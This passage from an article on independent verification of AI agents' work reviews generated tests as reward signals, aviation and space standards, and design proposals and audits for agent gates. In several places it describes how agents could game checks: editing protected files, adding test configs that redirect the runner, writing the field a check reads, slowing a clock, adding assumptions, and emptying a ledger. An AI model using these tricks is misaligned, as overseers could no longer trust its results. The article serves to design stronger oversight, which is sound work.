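*SWEPatchTest* draws more than half of its tasks from Pro, even after its quality filter removed 270 of Pro's 731 tasks. Any remaining errors in the official tests would make generated tests look worse than they are. If a fifth of the patches labelled correct were wrong, a flawless test suite would reject them and appear to have a *t* of 0.8. If some patches labelled wrong were correct, it would accept them and appear to have an *f* above zero. A single mislabelled patch would also prevent the suite from fully validating that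 patch's task.

But mislabelling can't explain all of the poor results. Suppose a fifth of the patches labelled correct are actually wrong, and GPT-5.6-sol's tests reject all of them. Its true *t* would then be 0.63 instead of 0.50, so the tests would still reject more than a third of the truly correct patches.

In studies of agents that check their own work, weak official tests usually make the agent's checks look better than they are, because both miss some of the same errors. If an agent's tests pass 100 candidates and the official tests pass 60 of those, the measured precision is 60%. If 12 of the 60 are wrong but pass both sets of tests, the true precision is 48%. Overly strict official tests lower the measured precision, so the net error can go in either direction.

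Comparisons between two methods on the same tasks are less affected, because the same official tests judge both. But these comparisons can miss improvements in cases the official tests do not cover. Xu and Wu's feedback led agents to write more informative checks without clearly increasing the number of resolved issues. If some agents then handled an extra edge case correctly, that number would not reflect it unless the official tests covered the case.

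### Generated tests as a training signal

A test with gaps can do lasting harm if developers reward a model for writing it. In *KIMI-DEV*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to fix bugs and to write tests. During reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward for writing a test that failed without the reference fix and passed with it. This is the same standard as reference recognition in *SWEPatchTest*, and some of the tests that earned the reward had obvious gaps.

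One such test was for a Django feature that escapes special characters in each item of a list. The official tests also check that the feature leaves alone any text the program has already marked as safe. The model's test omitted this case and still earned the reward. In another task, a test for the mathematics library SymPy omitted a required rule about powers. The researchers report that rising rewards therefore overstated how much the model's test writing had improved. They give only these two examples and do not estimate how common the problem was.

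The gaps did not affect the bug-fixing part of the training, because the researchers rewarded patches only for passing the official tests. They did matter when the trained model chose among its own patches. For each issue, the model wrote 40 patches and 40 tests, discarded tests that did not fail on the buggy program, and submitted the patch that did best on the remaining tests. It solved 60.4% of Verified issues this way, up from 48.0% with one patch and one test. Even with three patches and three tests, it solved more issues than a majority vote among 40 patches did.

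Choosing patches with the official tests would have solved even more issues, so the generated tests sometimes ranked a wrong patch above a correct one. This can happen if most of the model's 40 tests miss the same case.

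## Standards, design proposals and systems in use

Long before AI agents wrote software, engineers of aircraft, spacecraft and weapons had to decide who could check critical code. They usually rely on *independent verification and validation*, in which a separate team does the checking. Verification means comparing the software with its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job people need it for. Several proposals from 2026 adapt this practice to agents, and a few companies have reported how their own gates performed.

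### Independence in safety-critical software

The engineering association IEEE maintains IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation that distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) replaced the 2016 edition in August 2025. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) explains what the three kinds mean in practice.

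A technically independent team includes nobody who worked on the software. It forms its own understanding of the problem and uses its own tools where it can. If it has to share a compiler or simulator with the developers, it tests that tool separately, because a faulty tool could hide the same error from both teams. Managerial independence means that an outside organization decides what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means that an outside organization controls the budget, so the developers' managers cannot cut the checking short to save money.

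In the strictest arrangement, all three hold. The US Navy, for example, had one laboratory write software for its Trident submarines and another verify it. In the loosest arrangement, which the council calls embedded, the checkers work beside the developers and report to the same managers, so strictly speaking none of the three holds. An agent that calls a reviewer from inside its own loop comes close to the embedded form, since one program starts and instructs both the agent and the reviewer, and decides what to do with the verdict.

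Independent checking is expensive, so organizations reserve it for their riskiest work. NASA's *SWE-141* requires it for all projects in the agency's top category, for some in the second category depending on the payload's risk class, and for any others that senior managers select. DO-178C, the main document authorities use to approve civil airborne software, makes finer distinctions, with five levels based on the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, lists the number of objectives at each level.

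| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

In DO-178C, independence means only that the people who verify an item did not develop it. Between levels A and C, the total number of objectives falls by about an eighth, but the number that require independence falls by three-quarters. As the risk drops, the standard relaxes the independence requirements before it reduces the amount of checking.

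In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski says that DO-178C tests must follow from the requirements, and that generating them from the structure of the code violates the standard. Tests derived from the code risk confirming what it does instead of checking what it should do. Konstantinou and colleagues found the same risk when language models wrote tests after seeing faulty code.

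In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the safety argument implicit in DO-178C and observed that it relies fundamentally on the system requirements and on a separate safety process. A program can therefore meet every software objective and still do the wrong thing if its requirements are wrong.

### Five principles for agents

Sion and April adapt the three kinds of independence (technical, managerial and financial) to agents. Technical independence concerns the verifier's context and model. Managerial independence means that the generator's own loop does not start, configure or stop the verifier. They propose replacing financial independence with *incentive independence*, under which the verifier gains nothing when the generator succeeds. A verifier rewarded whenever the tests pass would fail this condition.

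They add five principles:

1. **No self-certification.** The generator's own tests never count as sufficient evidence for release.
2. **Withheld tests.** The generator learns about failures but never sees the tests that exposed them.
3. **Specification before code.** The verifier finalizes its first tests before it reads the program.
4. **Verification without repair.** The verifier demonstrates defects and leaves the fixing to the generator, because otherwise it would have its own work to defend.
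5. **Stated uncertainty.** The final report lists the evidence for each requirement and what nobody checked, and a person decides whether to release.

The third principle has the best support. In the experiment, a fresh copy of the generator wrote tests both before and after reading the code. The earlier tests alone accounted for 27 detections, the later tests alone for 7, and both sets for 186. All the verifiers withheld their tests and left repairs to the generator, so the results cannot show what the second and fourth principles contribute.

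Sion and April also want a person to approve a *verification contract* before any code is written. The contract lists what the developers must demonstrate and what kind of evidence will count. For the online shop in the opening example, it might include the guarantee that an order of exactly €100 ships free, so the approver would see the boundary case without reading the code. As in aviation, the required evidence would grow with the risk, so a rule about who may read private documents would need stronger tests than a text-formatting tool. The experiment gave verifiers the specification directly, so it did not test how well such contracts work.

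### Making the verdict binding

A separate verifier achieves little if the agent can ignore it. In Xu and Wu's experiment, agents received better evidence about their patches but could still submit them unchanged. Afoud and Wu therefore require a program outside the model to enforce each verdict. In their VReAct design, each verifier also checks one level of the task, such as a single step, the overall plan or the final answer, so that a rejection shows where to start repairs.

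The pilot used a small Llama model on questions that require combining four facts. Agents without verification answered none of the questions, because they kept searching until they reached a limit. Agents with binding checks and no planning stage were right in eight of ten runs and abstained in the other two. The second run of each question reproduced the first exactly, so the evidence is only four correct answers on five questions. The checked agents also had a rule against repeating the same action, which alone might have kept them from searching until the limit.

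A bad verifier does more harm when its verdicts are binding. In the same pilot, a model that judged plans rejected all five, objecting that they did not guarantee what a later search would find. No plan could have guaranteed that, so the system always fell back to working without one. The judge was the same model as the agent, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that it shared the agent's blind spots.

An agent can also get around a binding verdict by changing what the verifier examines. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a control program that guards against this. The program scans the workspace after each of the agent's turns and stops the run if the agent has changed a protected file or added a forbidden one. It also looks for new test configuration files, which can redirect the test runner to different tests without altering any existing test.

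These protections do not help if the agent supplies the value that the check reads. Suppose a customer must consent before a loan application proceeds, and the check reads a field called "consent logged". If the agent fills in that field, the check only shows that the agent claimed consent. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, therefore accepts a check only if it reads fields that the agent cannot write and its verdict changes when those fields change.

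### What each form of separation leaves open

The proposals combine several forms of separation that address different failures.

| What is separate | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the verifier starts a new conversation | The verifier inherits the generator's reasoning and choice of cases | The same model misreads the task again, or the code misleads it |
| Information: the verifier does not see the code, or the generator does not see the tests | Tests copy the program's faults, or the program fits only the visible tests | The specification is wrong or incomplete |
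| Authority: the generator cannot change or overrule the check | The agent weakens a test or submits despite a failure | The check is too weak, or it wrongly rejects correct work |
| Method: a program runs the code or checks a proof | A reviewer accepts a plausible but faulty argument | The test omits a case, or the expected result is wrong |
| Model: a different model does the checking | One model's particular blind spots | Errors that many models share, or a less capable verifier |

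*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) adds independently written requirements, which address a failure common to several rows of the table. If the generator's developers wrote an ambiguous specification, a second author may notice the ambiguity. A new conversation, a different model and a stricter control program would all start from the same text.

Changing the model is the form of independence that is hardest to evaluate from a system's design alone. Rhodes had four models from three companies decide which rules a simple program could check. A program can check "keep logs for 24 months", for example, but "the disclosure is adequate" requires judgement. When all four models agreed that a program could check a rule from financial or AI regulation, they were right 97% of the time. On the rules of a deployed credit agent, they were right only 83% of the time, because all four tended to make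 the same mistake. The percentages are approximate because a language model supplied the reference labels for these rules, but the drop is further reason not to treat agreement between companies' models as proof.

### Proof checkers and the meaning of a statement

Proof checkers take separation of method furthest. They test every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules, so they reject any argument with a gap, however persuasive. For the statement as written, *f* is practically zero no matter which model produced the proof. But someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses what people meant.

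The invariant subspace problem in mathematics concerns bounded linear operators on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, a space in which vectors have lengths and angles. It asks whether every such operator maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero subspace and the whole space. A proof that the answer is no has to construct an operator without such a subspace.

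If the formal statement omitted "infinite-dimensional", a one-dimensional space would prove that the answer is no, because it has no subspaces except zero and the whole space. A proof checker would accept this proof, which takes only a few lines. If the statement omitted "closed", it would be just as easy to prove that the answer is yes. Applying the operator repeatedly to any nonzero vector and collecting all finite linear combinations of the vector and the results gives a subspace that the operator maps into itself, and this subspace never fills an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. Both proofs would be valid, but the original question would remain unanswered.

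A person who reviews a machine-checked result has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof, which is usually far longer. Running the checker again, or using a second one, does not replace this reading.

Agents that work on computer chips could exploit the same gap. Wang points out that an agent could satisfy a timing requirement by slowing the clock, or remove a counterexample by adding an assumption that rules it out. Wang proposes that any change to a requirement or assumption should create a new version that needs separate approval. Wang also proposes that the control program record what kind of check succeeded, because finding no error within 20 steps is a weaker result than a proof for any number of steps, and a search that runs out of time establishes neither result. Wang's article does not test these rules on a real chip.

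### Reports from systems in use

HireNimbus, a company that runs websites, booking systems and payments for small service firms, has used separate agents for coding and testing in production. *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi, 2026) describes how a model first turns each request into a detailed contract. One agent writes the program from the contract, and another writes tests from the contract without seeing the program. When a test fails, the system classifies the cause as a bug, a gap in the contract, an ambiguity or noise. If the contract is ambiguous, the system revises it, because another attempt at the code would not resolve the ambiguity.

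Over three to four weeks, the company implemented 17 features and caught five bugs or gaps before merging the code. The system also let through two errors in a payment feature whose server code had passed all its tests after two rounds. The program ignored deposits paid outside the online payment service, so a customer who had paid $200 of a $1,000 bill in cash could have been charged the full amount. It also applied discounts incorrectly. The contract covered neither case, so the agents had no reason to implement or test them.

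Both errors fit the second row of the table, where separating information doesn't fix gaps in the specification. The company responded by making its process for writing contracts more thorough and adding reviews. Its figures don't give a value for *f*, because nobody knows how many other errors passed, and there was no comparison with a simpler process.

Bhardwaj and colleagues audited the gates in their own catalogue of 69 agent tasks, which range from accounting to legal documents. They took outputs that a gate had accepted, changed them so that they were clearly wrong, and ran the gate again. They also made harmless changes to see whether the gate rejected correct work. The audit found 47 defects in gates that had already passed review and shipped.

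In 34 cases, a gate accepted a defective output, sometimes after a first attempt to fix the gate. In 11, the gate reported that it could not run when it should have rejected the output, and in two it rejected correct work. One gate checked whether a set of accounts balanced but accepted an empty ledger, so an agent could have passed by deleting every entry. Another looked for invented legal citations but built its search pattern from a list of real citations, so it never examined a citation to a publication that didn't exist.

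The gates in this catalogue are ordinary programs, so their verdicts do not vary from run to run as a model's can. But models increasingly write such programs, and a checker can share the blind spots of the model that produced the document even if the agent cannot alter it. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this their most consequential open problem. They cite related work in which two copies of one model, each doing part of a task, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. To measure the effect in gates, they propose having one model write defective outputs and testing these against gates written by the same model and by a different one.

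*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) describes a platform at the company Uniphore that improves its own agents. Before training a model, the platform ran a gate in which a language model scored the variety of the training data. The score was supposed to fall if a few examples dominated. In the setting the company used, the gate returned 0.250 in all 40 test runs, however unbalanced the data were. The same thing happened in 9 of the 37 configurations in the paper, all with the smallest of three judge models.

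Nobody had noticed the fault because the gate always produced a plausible number and never an error. Wang and Qi recommend removing the property a gate is supposed to measure and checking that the score changes, which takes only a few model calls. They also got better results by replacing a vague instruction with an exact one. When the instruction was to score data at most 0.10 if more than half of it came from one source, the judge did so in all 30 runs. Under the original wording, it never scored such data that low.

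### How much data a gate needs

To show that a gate's *f* is low, a team has to run the gate on wrong candidates and count how many it accepts. If *f* is 5%, the probability that the gate rejects all of *n* independent wrong candidates is 0.95^*n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 59. A team whose gate rejects 59 out of 59 can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that *f* is at most 5%. Each false acceptance raises the number of candidates required.

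| False acceptances found | Wrong candidates needed to show *f* ≤ 5% | Wrong candidates needed to show *f* ≤ 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

A better generator makes this harder because it produces fewer errors to test with. To collect 59 failures, the team needs about 118 tasks if the generator fails on half of them, and about 590 if it fails on a tenth. The team also needs a trusted evaluator to identify the failures.

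The failures used to test a verifier should come from separate tasks. Wang and Qi compared a language-model judge with a benchmark's own checks on 80 attempts at 20 airline-booking tasks. The judge accepted 4 of the 42 failed attempts, all from the same task. Repeating a task mostly repeats the same error, so the 42 failures provide much less information than failures on 42 separate tasks would.

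Pooling many gates causes a similar problem. After repairing the 47 defects, Bhardwaj and colleagues found no false acceptances among 209 damaged outputs and calculated an upper limit of 1.8%. But 171 of these outputs came from simple automatic changes spread over 57 tasks, an average of three per gate. The 1.8% limit applies to the average rate across the gates. A single gate that correctly rejected three damaged outputs could still have an *f* as high as 63%.

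A count also covers only the kinds of error that the team tested. The audit's automatic changes destroyed whole files, for instance by emptying them. Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested the same gates with subtler damage that kept a file's structure but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such outputs (23%), including a data-processing agreement with all the required headings and no text beneath them. The team had earlier fixed this fault in a gate for another type of document but had not checked similar gates for it.

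Teams can distort the count without meaning to. In the first round of the audit, 84 of 233 altered outputs produced a message that the gate could not run, and the measurement excluded them. The gates handled many of these outputs worst, so the false-acceptance rate looked perfect. Stopping when the result looks good also weakens the conclusion. For a log that keeps growing, Bhardwaj and colleagues use a limit that remains valid at any stopping point, but on their data it was 19%, compared with 7% for the ordinary limit.

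### What independent checking costs

In Sion and April's experiment, a fresh copy wrote tests from the specification, using about 67,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per program. After the rescoring, its tests made 20 more detections than the generator's own. A second phase, in which the copy also read the code, nearly doubled token use but added only five detections.

Separating verifiers from developers also delays feedback. According to the National Research Council, the US Air Force found that the further a verification team was from daily development, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. Agents shorten this delay but do not remove it. Sengupta and colleagues report that a complete run of their system can take several minutes and that people still had to resolve some failures. If agents produce candidate changes faster than tools and reviewers can process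 them, the queue grows and fewer changes may reach users.

The main drawback of a gate is often that it blocks correct work. A gate with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 that receives 90 correct candidates and 10 wrong ones blocks nine of the correct ones and seven of the wrong ones. If blocked candidates are lost, the gate is worth having only if a wrong submission does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A gate that blocked correct work as often as the strictest tests in Sion and April's experiment (8 times in 15) would block 48 of the 90 correct candidates. Even if it stopped all ten wrong ones, it would be worth having only if a wrong submission did at least 4.8 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

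That may be true of payments or medical records, but it is hardly true of a text-formatting tool. This is a reason to match the strictness of the gate to the risk, as aviation does. A strict gate also does less harm if somebody reviews rejections before discarding the work. Sion and April recommend showing the reviewer which tests the generator disputes and why.

Wang and Qi let a change to an agent go live without human approval only if the platform has kept the old version to restore and has measured how reliable the verifier is. In their tests, restoring a saved prompt returned the agent to its original behaviour, but asking a model to reconstruct the old prompt did not. The changes altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation while they were live, and restoring the prompt could not reverse those outcomes.
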